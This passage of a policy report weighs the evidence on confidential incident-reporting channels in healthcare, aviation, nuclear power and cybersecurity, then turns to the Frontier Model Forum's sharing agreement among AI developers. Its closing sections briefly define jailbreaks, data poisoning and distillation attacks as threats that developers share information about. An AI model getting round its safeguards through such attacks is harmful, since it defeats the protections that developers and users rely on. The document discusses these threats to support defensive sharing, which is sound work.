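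Doctors and hospitals expect this uncertainty to reduce reporting. In *Court rules patient-safety info subject to litigation discovery*, an American Medical Association article on the Charles case, Parks warned that sharing suffers when reports can be used in lawsuits. The hospital side made the same prediction in its brief on the 2016 guidance. Both groups wanted a broad privilege. Court cases can't show whether their prediction was right, because cases arise only over documents that someone wrote.

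Hospitals didn't stop reporting. CHPSO collected its large total for 2019 while trial courts were still applying the sole-purpose test. Its members were mainly in California, though, so the figure is weak evidence about Florida or Kentucky, where hospitals had more reason to worry. It also doesn't show how many more reports a firmer privilege would have produced. The cases partly support premise 3, because they show that hospitals can report a great deal under an imperfect privilege, but they don't establish that the privilege caused the reporting.

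## Whether Patient Safety Organizations made care safer

PSOs have collected millions of reports, but a report prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. There is good evidence that member hospitals value their PSOs, and there are believable accounts of PSOs helping particular hospitals prevent harm. Nobody has shown that PSOs lowered the rate of harm across the United States, and the existing figures are too coarse to settle the question.

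Most of the evidence comes from the Office of Inspector General at HHS (HHS OIG), which evaluated the PSO programme in 2019 and 2025 and has separately measured how often hospitals harm patients.

### What members think of their PSOs

For the 2019 evaluation, HHS OIG drew a random sample of 600 from the 3,400 general hospitals that treat Medicare patients. Two had closed, and 474 of the other 598 (79%) answered. Of those 474, 59% worked with a PSO, and about two-thirds of them had done so for five years or less.

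Almost all member hospitals (97%) found the relationship valuable, and half called it very valuable. Eighty per cent thought that the PSO's feedback and analysis had helped prevent harmful events, and 72% thought it had helped them understand why events happened. Sixty-three per cent believed that the feedback had measurably improved safety. HHS OIG did not verify the answers, so it is unclear what, if anything, those hospitals had measured.

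These percentages cover only hospitals that belonged to a PSO. Of all general hospitals, about 47% belonged to a PSO and credited it with preventing harm, and about 37% belonged to one and credited it with a measurable improvement. The staff who answered may also have helped choose the PSO, which would give them a reason to think well of it.

Among hospitals that did not join a PSO, 97% gave overlap with other safety work as a reason, 87% cited the workload and 67% saw too little value in joining. Many knew little about PSOs. Most (79%) were still working with another outside organisation to improve safety.

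The survey also bears on premise 3, that legal protection would remove enough of the fear that keeps firms silent. Among members, 83% said the privilege was very important in their decision to join, and nearly three-quarters of non-members cited doubts about whether the law would protect their data. Legal protection therefore seems to affect whether hospitals join. But members cited the chance to improve safety more often than the privilege, and non-members cited legal doubt less often than duplicated work, which a stronger privilege would not have reduced.

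### Help for particular hospitals

One hospital told HHS OIG that its PSO had warned members about a malfunction in a medical device. The hospital found that it had the device and fixed the problem. PSOs are meant to spread such warnings, and this one may well have prevented an injury, but nobody can say how many patients the device would otherwise have harmed.

Members also praised safe tables, the closed meetings between hospitals. One PSO reported that its membership had quadrupled since it began holding them. Its staff said that hospitals hesitate to submit written reports but "will talk in a protected environment". That preference makes sense after the Kentucky and Florida rulings, because a conversation leaves fewer documents for a patient's lawyer to request.

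In their published accounts, PSOs tend to measure activity. *The Child Health PSO at 10 Years* (Levy, Conrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a PSO for children's hospitals in which every member takes part in case-based learning. It reports strong engagement but acknowledges that a PSO can affect patient care only if its members build what it produces into their own work.

In its 2025 evaluation, HHS OIG accepted that PSOs had achieved "important successes regionally and within individual health systems". The individual stories are credible, but they are a biased sample, because a hospital that ignored a warning has much less reason to talk about it than one that acted on the same warning.

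### Why the programme fell short nationally

HHS OIG nevertheless concluded in its 2025 evaluation that the programme had fallen short in helping hospitals learn and improve on a national scale. It based this on AHRQ's voluntary 2023 survey of PSOs, which 74 of the 108 listed PSOs answered, and on interviews with five PSOs, four hospitals, AHRQ officials and outside experts. The interviews can identify obstacles but can't show how common each one is.

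The evaluation did not update the 59% participation figure from 2019. It found that 28 of the 44 PSOs that worked with hospitals served hospitals in every state. But in 2022 only three of those 44 sent data to the national database. The 2019 survey had already found one cause. At that time, 31 of 74 PSOs could not contribute because they neither collected reports in the Common Formats, AHRQ's standard definitions, nor converted reports to them. Of the 18 PSOs that had ever contributed, three had supplied 87% of the records. The database was also delayed. In 2010 AHRQ expected it to be ready for hospitals' data by February 2011, but its public website did not open until June 2019.

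HHS OIG identified four barriers.

**Overlap with other safety programmes.** A hospital may have to report one event to several bodies, each of which wants different information. Medicare collects data on patients' falls to adjust what it pays hospitals. One PSO found those data of little use for preventing falls, so its members had to collect a second set of data. Another said that the reporting burden directly limited what it could collect. AHRQ denied that the programme was poorly aligned with others and pointed to PSOs' part in several national safety efforts.

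**Doubt about the legal protection.** Some hospitals avoid PSOs because they fear that a court will not uphold the privilege, and some PSO members withhold reports. State inspectors working for Medicare have asked hospitals for privileged material. Other hospitals distrust the national database and worry that HHS will punish them for events they submit to it, even though HHS never sees the identifiable reports. Experts at a patient-safety group worried instead that hospitals were using the privilege to hide harm from patients and their families.

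Most of the PSOs that HHS OIG interviewed do not accept reports from patients or relatives. Many in the field are unsure whether the privilege would cover such a report. These PSOs may therefore miss things that patients or relatives noticed but staff did not record.

**Old technology.** Contributing to the database costs a PSO money, and the broad trends AHRQ publishes in return are of little use to hospitals. HHS OIG suggested that AI could convert free-text reports into the standard format. It also proposed a federated system, in which each organisation runs the same query on its own data and sends back only the result. AHRQ replied that it could not afford to link the database to other federal ones in this way.

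AHRQ accepted all four recommendations that followed. According to HHS OIG, by March 2026 it had carried out two, on involving patients and on explaining how the database protects reports. The other two, on overlap and technology, remain open.

### How much harm hospitals notice and fix

A PSO can learn only about events that a hospital notices. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, measured how many they notice. Reviewers had already read the medical records of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and found 299 events in which care harmed a patient. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded those events.

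Hospitals provided information on 266 of the events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the hospitals' systems missed 49% of these events and captured 94 (35%). HHS OIG couldn't determine whether the other 16% had been captured. Hospitals were no better at catching severe harm than temporary harm. In nearly half of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. A privilege does not help in those cases, because fear was not what kept staff from reporting.

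Recording an event seldom led to a change. HHS OIG had enough information to follow up 48 of the 94 recorded events. Hospitals investigated 17 of these and made improvements, such as to training or monitoring, after 11. If those 48 were typical, about one in ten of all harm events, including those never recorded, led to any improvement. Staff often said they had not investigated because they already knew the cause or because the harm was an expected risk of the treatment.

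These findings cast doubt on premise 4, that members would turn shared reports into fixes, but they concern hospitals' internal systems. A PSO could in principle do better, because it can see that a complication one hospital considers normal is rare elsewhere. Still, most of the sampled hospitals told HHS OIG that they worked with a PSO, so membership did not ensure that they noticed harm or acted on it.

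Mandatory reporting also did poorly. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that Medicare or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 recorded events, and that hospitals reported five of the 15. Two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. HHS OIG also counted voluntary reports to other bodies, but it had to leave out reports to PSOs because the 2005 Act protects that information, so it could not learn how many of the 94 events had reached a PSO.

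### Harm rates over ten years

HHS OIG's first national measurement of harm happened to cover October 2008, the month before HHS published the PSO rules and just before the first PSOs began work. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* compares that month with October 2018. Two other studies, starting with HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, measured how much harm hospitals' own systems miss.

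| Measure | Earlier | Later | Difficulty in comparing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalised Medicare patients who suffered harm | 27% (October 2008) | 25% (October 2018) | The difference is small enough to be chance |
| Share of that harm that better care could have prevented | Nearly half | 43% | Reviewers have to judge what was preventable |
| Harm events that hospitals' systems missed | 86% (2012 report) | 49% (2025 report) | The later study counted more kinds of system |

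The fall from 86% to 49% may mean that hospitals became much better at detecting harm without their staff reporting any more of it. The earlier study covered only incident reporting systems, in which a member of staff has to file a report. The later one also counted other surveillance methods, and hospitals most often caught the 94 events through real-time monitoring and reviews of medical records.

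The harm rate barely changed. The 2018 figure came from a sample of 770 patients and could be wrong by about three percentage points in either direction, which is more than the difference between the two years. If PSOs had cut harm by a tenth in member hospitals, and those hospitals treated 59% of patients, the national rate would have fallen from 27% to about 25.4%. A survey of this size could not reliably distinguish that from no change. HHS OIG's figures are therefore compatible with a modest benefit from PSOs or with none, though they do rule out a dramatic national improvement, such as a halving of the rate.

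### Why the effect of a reporting system is hard to measure

Suppose Eastfield, the fictional hospital with the heparin error, joins a PSO, and its recorded medication errors rise from 10 to 20 a month. The nurses may be making more mistakes, or they may have become more willing to report them. A successful reporting system should increase reports at first, even as care gets safer, so the number of reports can't be used to measure harm.

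An independent review of medical records avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. But Eastfield's harm rate might still fall after it joins because it bought electronic prescribing software in the same year, or because harm was falling everywhere. To separate these causes, a researcher would need Eastfield's rate before it joined and the rates over the same period at similar hospitals that did not join.

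Non-member hospitals similar to PSO members are hard to find, because hospitals choose whether to join and those with keen safety staff are probably more likely to do so. Their patients might have fared better anyway, which would make PSOs look more effective than they are. But most non-members were getting help from some other safety organisation, so comparing them with members would show only how much more a PSO helps than the alternatives, and would understate its effect compared with no help at all.

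No published study seems to have made even this imperfect comparison for PSO membership. The National Institutes of Health searched the literature on behalf of HHS OIG and found few studies of the programme's value. AHRQ officials did not know whether PSOs were taking part in any HHS-funded safety research.

The closest evidence comes from Solutions for Patient Safety, a network of children's hospitals that received federal money under a different scheme. Its members reported outcomes under common definitions, but they also adopted specific measures to prevent each kind of harm. An early evaluation covered 33 hospitals that had volunteered and paid a yearly fee, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Children's hospitals' solutions for patient safety collaborative impact on hospital-acquired harm* (2018). Its results were therefore subject to self-selection. A later analysis of 99 hospitals adjusted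 for trends already under way when each group joined. After that adjustment, joining was associated with improvement in three of the eight kinds of harm: bloodstream infections from catheters, serious falls and harm from drugs. This result is encouraging for networks that combine shared data with specific preventive measures, but it can't show what sharing data alone would have done.

### Keystone, and the attempt to repeat it in England

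The best-known success of this combined kind is the Keystone project in Michigan. It aimed to prevent bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, the tubes that intensive-care staff insert into a large vein. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*, a follow-up study of the project, cites an estimate of 82,000 such infections a year in American intensive care, with up to 28,000 deaths.

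Keystone gave staff in its units a short checklist: wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, use full sterile barriers, prefer the vein under the collarbone and remove any catheter the patient no longer needed. The units also entered their infection rates in a shared online tool, where each could compare its rates with the others'. They held weekly conference calls for the first six weeks and met at workshops every six months.

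*An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) compared infection rates before and after the intervention. The mean rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 within 18 months, according to AHRQ's summary, *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero in three months.

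That study had no control group, so it couldn't establish that the project caused the fall. Later research with controls suggests that much of the effect was real. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) describes a comparison of 95 Keystone hospitals with 364 others in the region. Deaths in hospital fell by more at the Keystone hospitals, but deaths within 30 days showed no significant difference. The paper also cites a randomised trial outside Michigan in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend.

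England tried to repeat this success between 2009 and 2011 through Matching Michigan, a programme that recruited more than 200 intensive-care units. By the end, adult units reported 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly Michigan's rate. In a simple before-and-after study, the programme would have looked like a clear success.

But the English units had joined in four successive groups, so researchers could also track the units still waiting to join. Infections fell just as fast in those units, and each new group started at about the rate the previous group had already reached. Infections caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at the same pace. England's health department had been promoting nearly the same practices since 2007, and most of the improvement may have come from that earlier effort. The programme's publicity could also have influenced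 the waiting units, in which case the comparison understates the programme's effect.

Part of the fall may not have been real, because units collected and reported their own figures. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports large differences in how units detected and diagnosed infections. A unit that takes fewer blood samples finds fewer infections. Among 17 units that let outsiders check their records, the rate of blood cultures ranged from about five to about 40 per 100 patient-days.

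Dixon-Woods and colleagues observed 17 of the participating units and interviewed their staff. The programme had transformed one unit, strengthened work already under way in five and changed little in the other 11. In the transformed unit, staff were shocked to learn how high their infection rate was. A determined senior doctor persuaded his colleagues to follow the checklist, and had nurses watch and interrupt anyone who broke it. Some of the other units dismissed high rates as bad data, or took low rates as proof that they had nothing to change. Staff in several places suspected that the government would use the figures to shame them, although the organisers had promised to use the data only for learning.

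The Michigan and English results support a narrower version of premise 4 than a general reporting channel needs. Keystone's units shared one measure of harm and already knew how to reduce that harm. A PSO receives reports of many kinds of events and often has to find a remedy before it can recommend one. The warning about the faulty medical device was more like Keystone, because every hospital that received it could check for the device and fix it. Alder's unmonitored scheduled jobs are also this kind of fault. Even then, a member can receive good data and a good remedy without changing what it does, as the 11 English units showed.

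## What aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity show

A hospital can ignore a good warning from its patient safety organization (PSO), and the PSO can do nothing about it. The confidential channels in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity each differ from a PSO in one important way. In aviation, the regulator waives the penalty for people who report their own mistakes. In nuclear power, the intermediary inspects and grades its members. In cybersecurity, Congress has exempted firms from antitrust law and some lawsuits when they warn each other about attacks.

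### Reporting mistakes to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low the controller's clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's.

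The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines and pilots, started a voluntary reporting programme the following April. It soon concluded that people would report more freely to another organisation. In August 1975 it asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive and analyse the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else who sees a hazard.

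A pilot who mishears an instruction and climbs 500 feet above her assigned altitude has broken a federal rule, even if nobody is hurt, and the controller may have noticed. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how she can report it. She describes the event on a NASA form and puts her name and contact details on an identification strip, which NASA can use to contact her with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip, returns it to her and keeps no copy. An analyst deletes anything else in the account that could identify her or the other people involved.

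The stamped strip is her proof that she reported. If the FAA hears about the climb from the controller, it can still find that she broke the rule. But it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

- She sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and didn't show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
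- The FAA had not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

The "inadvertent" test excludes some violations that were not deliberate. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a pilot who lost the waiver over one such violation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears pilots' appeals, agreed that his conduct was not inadvertent.

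The FAA also may not use a report to NASA, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement case. Neither this protection nor the waiver covers crimes or accidents. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name attached, so it tells people not to send them. In practice the system handles near misses, hazards and minor violations, while investigators with legal powers deal with crashes.

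NASA protects people who report to its Aviation Safety Reporting System mainly by not keeping their names. It returns the strip that identifies the reporter, so nobody can make NASA hand it over. The FAA wrote in 2021 that the system's confidentiality had never been breached under NASA's management. Anonymity also lets NASA put the reports in a public database. A patient safety organization (PSO) instead relies on a legal privilege to keep its reports from a patient's lawyer, and most of what it receives stays with its members.

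ASRS now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*. It has sent more than 8,150 safety alerts to organisations that could correct a hazard. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* explains that NASA does not verify the reports and leaves the proper authorities to decide whether to act. The totals measure how much people use the system, not how many accidents it has prevented. The reports are also a skewed sample, because pilots have the strongest reason to report when they fear a penalty.

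Railways tried to copy ASRS with much less success. NASA also runs the railways' Confidential Close Call Reporting System, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined, according to Wei and Heim, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. A trusted intermediary was evidently not enough, probably in part because a railroad has to join before its staff can take part, whereas a pilot can write to NASA without asking her airline. Wei and Heim also credit the FAA with involving the aviation industry early in the design of ASRS.

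### Pooled flight data and the fall in airline deaths

An airliner's recorder logs its speed, altitude and control settings throughout the flight, so it can capture problems that pilots don't notice and therefore can't report. Many airlines download this data after landing to look for problems such as approaches flown too fast. Since 2007, US airlines have pooled this kind of data, along with staff reports, in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs it for the FAA and the industry. An airline can compare its rate of unstable approaches with the industry's, but it can't look up a named rival's. FAA rules also stop the agency from using an airline's recorded flight data to punish the airline or its pilots, except for crimes and deliberate acts.

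Automatic recording avoids one of the main weaknesses of hospital reporting, where staff often fail to recognise harm. AI developers' logs could avoid it too, because they record an agent's commands whether or not an engineer found them suspicious at the time.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions, uses the pooled data to choose safety measures and check whether they work. It began in the late 1990s to cut the risk of death on US airlines by 80% within about ten years. Its members studied past accidents, agreed on remedies and tracked how many airlines had adopted them. According to the FAA, fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

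Sharing can't explain all of that fall. The pooled data programme started only in 2007, so the team's early work relied mostly on accident investigations. The FAA attributes part of the fall to new aircraft and regulations. For example, it required airliners to carry a better terrain-warning system by 2005, which addressed the kind of crash that killed the TWA passengers. Airline travel had also been getting safer in many countries for decades. Fatal crashes were so rare that a few bad years could distort the comparison, and the mid-1990s had several large crashes. As with the Keystone project's first results, there was no control group to show what would have happened without sharing.

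Aviation has also failed to act on data it already had. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. In records from October 2021 to December 2024, investigators found 85 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA could have spotted the pattern before the crash, but it did not move the helicopter route.

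### Nuclear power plants that inspect each other

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 also repeated a near miss. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn its other customers, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake 18 months after the Davis-Besse incident. Part of their reactor's core melted.

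US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Like a PSO, INPO collects incident reports and sends the lessons to its members, but it also inspects their plants. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies visits each plant, watches people work and writes a confidential report. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. At a private annual meeting, chief executives learn in front of their peers how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a company pays more if its plant has a poor grade.

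INPO's inspectors can therefore check whether a plant has fixed a fault that other plants reported, but they can't force the plant to fix it. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little result. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, used a power that INPO lacked when it closed the plant in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure had its greatest effect after the closure, when INPO sent the owner's directors a harsh account of the company's leadership and the most senior executives soon left.

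INPO did all this without a privilege like the one Congress gave PSOs. Its members promise to keep its reports confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports from a freedom-of-information request, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. Nuclear power therefore fits poorly with premise 3, on legal protection, because the companies accepted far more intrusion than any PSO imposes, with weaker protection from the courts.

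American nuclear utilities had unusual reasons to share safety information. Most were regional monopolies in 1979 and lost no customers by helping each other. They also feared that another meltdown anywhere would turn the public against every plant in the country. AI developers might come to share that fear, but they compete for customers.

Reactors became more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies earned more from plants that ran without interruption. Inspections can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through nearly the full thickness of the reactor's steel lid. Both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant during the years the damage was growing.

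### Sharing cyber threats under the 2015 Act

Competing banks face many of the same criminals. Since 1999 they have exchanged warnings through a member-funded information sharing and analysis centre, and other industries have set up their own. A bank that discovers new malicious software sends the software's technical details to the centre, which can remove the bank's name and alert the other members the same day. Each warning carries a colour code that shows how widely recipients may share it.

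Congress tried to encourage such exchanges with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects the sharing of *cyber threat indicators* and *defensive measures*. An indicator is technical information that describes an attack, or a weakness that attackers could use. A defensive measure is a technique or device for detecting, preventing or limiting an attack. Before sharing an indicator, a firm must remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. A proposed antitrust exemption for AI security risks borrows the Act's definitions of both terms.

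The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets companies exchange threat indicators and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help each other deal with a threat, without violating antitrust law. They still may not exchange prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans.

The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* requires courts to dismiss any lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator in the way the Act allows. A bank's customers, for example, can't sue it for telling a rival about an attack, but they can still sue over the attack itself. The Act also creates no duty to act on a warning, which makes it safer for a company to receive one.

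The disclosure exemption covers information companies give the government. Freedom-of-information laws do not apply to it, and under the U.S. Code a company that shares it keeps any trade-secret protection or privilege it already had. Regulators may use the information to help write cybersecurity rules but not to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) gives court proceedings as an example of where the Act prevents disclosure. But these provisions do not create a general privilege like a PSO's, and a bank's own records of an attack are not exempt from discovery merely because it shared an indicator taken from them.

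### Two lapses and a short renewal

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, and it expired during a government shutdown. Its protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The legal commentary *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that the February renewal was retroactive to the original expiry date. The renewal set a new expiry date of September 30, which a stopgap funding law then moved to December 11, 2026.

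A long renewal has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will accept one only if it also bars federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want the annual defence bill to extend the protections to 2035. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) that the short renewals make it hard for companies to plan.

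The lapses are a rough test of premise 3. If legal protection were the main reason companies share, sharing should have fallen sharply when the protection lapsed. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

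This is only one person's impression, and both lapses were short. Companies may have guessed that Congress would restore the protection retroactively, as it did. But experts told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that uncertainty about liability is a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools. The Act does not mention AI, though Daniel believes its definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about it. He would like Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which somebody copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

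### The decline of automated sharing

The government's own sharing system provides better figures. Since 2016 the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service through which participants' computers exchange indicators in real time. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) audits it. These figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

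| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation in the system fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The volume of indicators depended heavily on single contributors. Volume collapsed in 2022 after one federal participant, which had supplied about nine million indicators, stopped sharing. In 2024 volume recovered to one of its highest annual levels even though participation had fallen, mainly because one security company joined and supplied 89% of the indicators available to all participants.

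The Act was in force throughout this period, so a lack of legal protection can't explain the decline. An earlier audit found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. The quality of the information may also have been a problem, since DHS OIG (2022) had found limited progress in improving it. For its 2025 report, DHS OIG asked 135 participants for their views. The 10 who replied found the service useful, but the other 125 may well have been less enthusiastic.

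Sharing through one government system declined, but total sharing may not have, because some companies may have switched to sector centres or commercial services, where the Act also protects them. Mondaq's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works but Barriers Remain* describes a joint review in which seven inspectors general judged sharing under the Act adequate but found barriers. Still, the audits show that broad legal protection did not keep companies in a system whose operators did little to recruit them. AI developers with similar protection would still need an intermediary that gives them a reason to keep participating.

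### Design choices across nine industries

Wei and Heim studied nine industries, including these three. In those industries, regulators usually run the mandatory reporting systems, which mostly cover serious harm. Systems for reporting near misses tend to be voluntary, and other bodies often run the voluntary systems that companies and their staff use. A regulator may be reluctant to ask for reports that could make its own oversight look poor.

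Several channels can work better than one, because different people see different things. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation staff, according to Wei and Heim. They cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. But separate systems need common definitions. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, which makes it hard to combine the data.

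Vague or badly written rules also let companies avoid reporting. Some state laws excused firms from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and firms used the exemption even when the thief had taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would adopt a voluntary system as readily as aviation did. Developers compete more fiercely over technical information, and the AI industry has almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programmes. A close relationship between developers and a regulator could also lead the regulator to serve the industry's interests. The comparison describes how existing systems work but does not measure which designs prevent the most harm.

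INPO is the only one of these channels in which the intermediary routinely inspects its members:

| Channel | Who receives reports | Protection | Power to act on reports | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA | Names removed; no use in enforcement; penalty waived for some violations | Can send alerts but not orders | Heavy use; effect on accidents unknown |
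| Pooled flight data | MITRE, for the FAA and airlines | Rivals' names hidden; limits on enforcement | Industry and the FAA agree on remedies; the FAA can make rules | Fatality risk fell 83% in 1998–2008, mostly before pooling began |
| INPO | INPO | Members' promises; some protection from freedom-of-information requests | Inspections, grades, peer pressure and insurance costs | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns, but regulation also tightened |
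| Sector sharing centres | The centre and its members | The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption and liability protection | None; each member decides | Little visible change during the Act's lapses |
| Automated Indicator Sharing | CISA and participants | The same, plus the disclosure exemption | None; each participant decides | Participants fell from 304 to 105 in 2020–2024 |

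## The channels AI developers have now

As of early December 2026, rival AI developers have one working confidential channel, an agreement among the members of the Frontier Model Forum. It covers a narrow range of information, and nearly everything outsiders know about its use comes from the Forum itself. Two other bodies are still only planned. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies formed in late July 2026, has drafted a proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), to which organisations would report incidents and near misses. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would write rules on how developers report incidents.

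| | Forum agreement | SAFE | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In use since March 2025 | Draft of August 2026 | Founders hope to launch by early 2027 |
| Who belongs | Six large developers | Organisations that choose to join | Undecided |
| What firms share | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Incidents and near misses | Undecided; the body would set reporting rules |
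| Who receives it | Other members | The exchange and affected organisations; the public gets some findings | Unknown |
| Protection | Confidentiality; the other legal terms are unpublished | Confidentiality, with no shield from lawsuits or regulators | Unknown |
| Known use | Members have shared, but the Forum gives no figures | None | None |

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Since it began in July 2023, the Forum has had a mandate to help developers share safety information. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a House subcommittee in June by the Forum's executive director, lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six have signed what Meserole called a voluntary "side agreement" on sharing. Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral and the leading Chinese developers are outside it.

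The agreement covers three categories, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functionality. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which somebody plants harmful material in a model's training data.
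- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share what they know about possible attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

For example, a member that discovers a new jailbreak could send it to the other five, which could test it on their own models and block it. The Forum describes the scope of this sharing as narrow. The information must concern frontier AI specifically, and the purpose is to manage major risks to national security and public safety.

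The Forum has not published the agreement. It says it worked out "necessary legal protections" with members' lawyers but doesn't describe them. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a member would owe the others if it leaked a report, or whether the Forum's staff remove the sender's name before passing a report on. Removing the name might not do much to hide the sender, since a recipient would have only five possible senders to consider. The word "voluntary" suggests that a member may withhold any information it likes.

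The protections leave some doubt about what firms may share under antitrust and export-control law, and about when information they volunteer to a government agency might become public. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on both. He thought strengthening the existing channels, one of which his own organisation runs, would be faster and more effective than creating a new one.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had successfully shared information in the covered categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". According to the Forum, this helped members make their models safer and helped the Forum write guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update contains no figures and describes no specific cases, so it doesn't show how often members share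 information or whether a few firms do most of the sharing.

The Forum could publish more without revealing secrets. NASA counts the reports it receives from pilots, and federal auditors publish figures for the government's cyber-threat system, so outsiders know that one company supplied most of that system's 2024 volume. The Forum could similarly publish how many reports each member sent, without naming the members, and how many reports led another member to change something.

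The update also announced plans to try sharing information with frontier developers outside the Forum. The Forum's web page for news on the subject, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists no such trial. Its latest entry is the May 2026 issue brief on incident reporting.

In April 2026 the press reported that AI developers were sharing information about adversarial distillation, which means copying a model by using its answers. Meserole did not describe any such exchange to Congress two months later, but he said that distillation makes other threats worse because it transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. He wanted guidance specifically on distillation.

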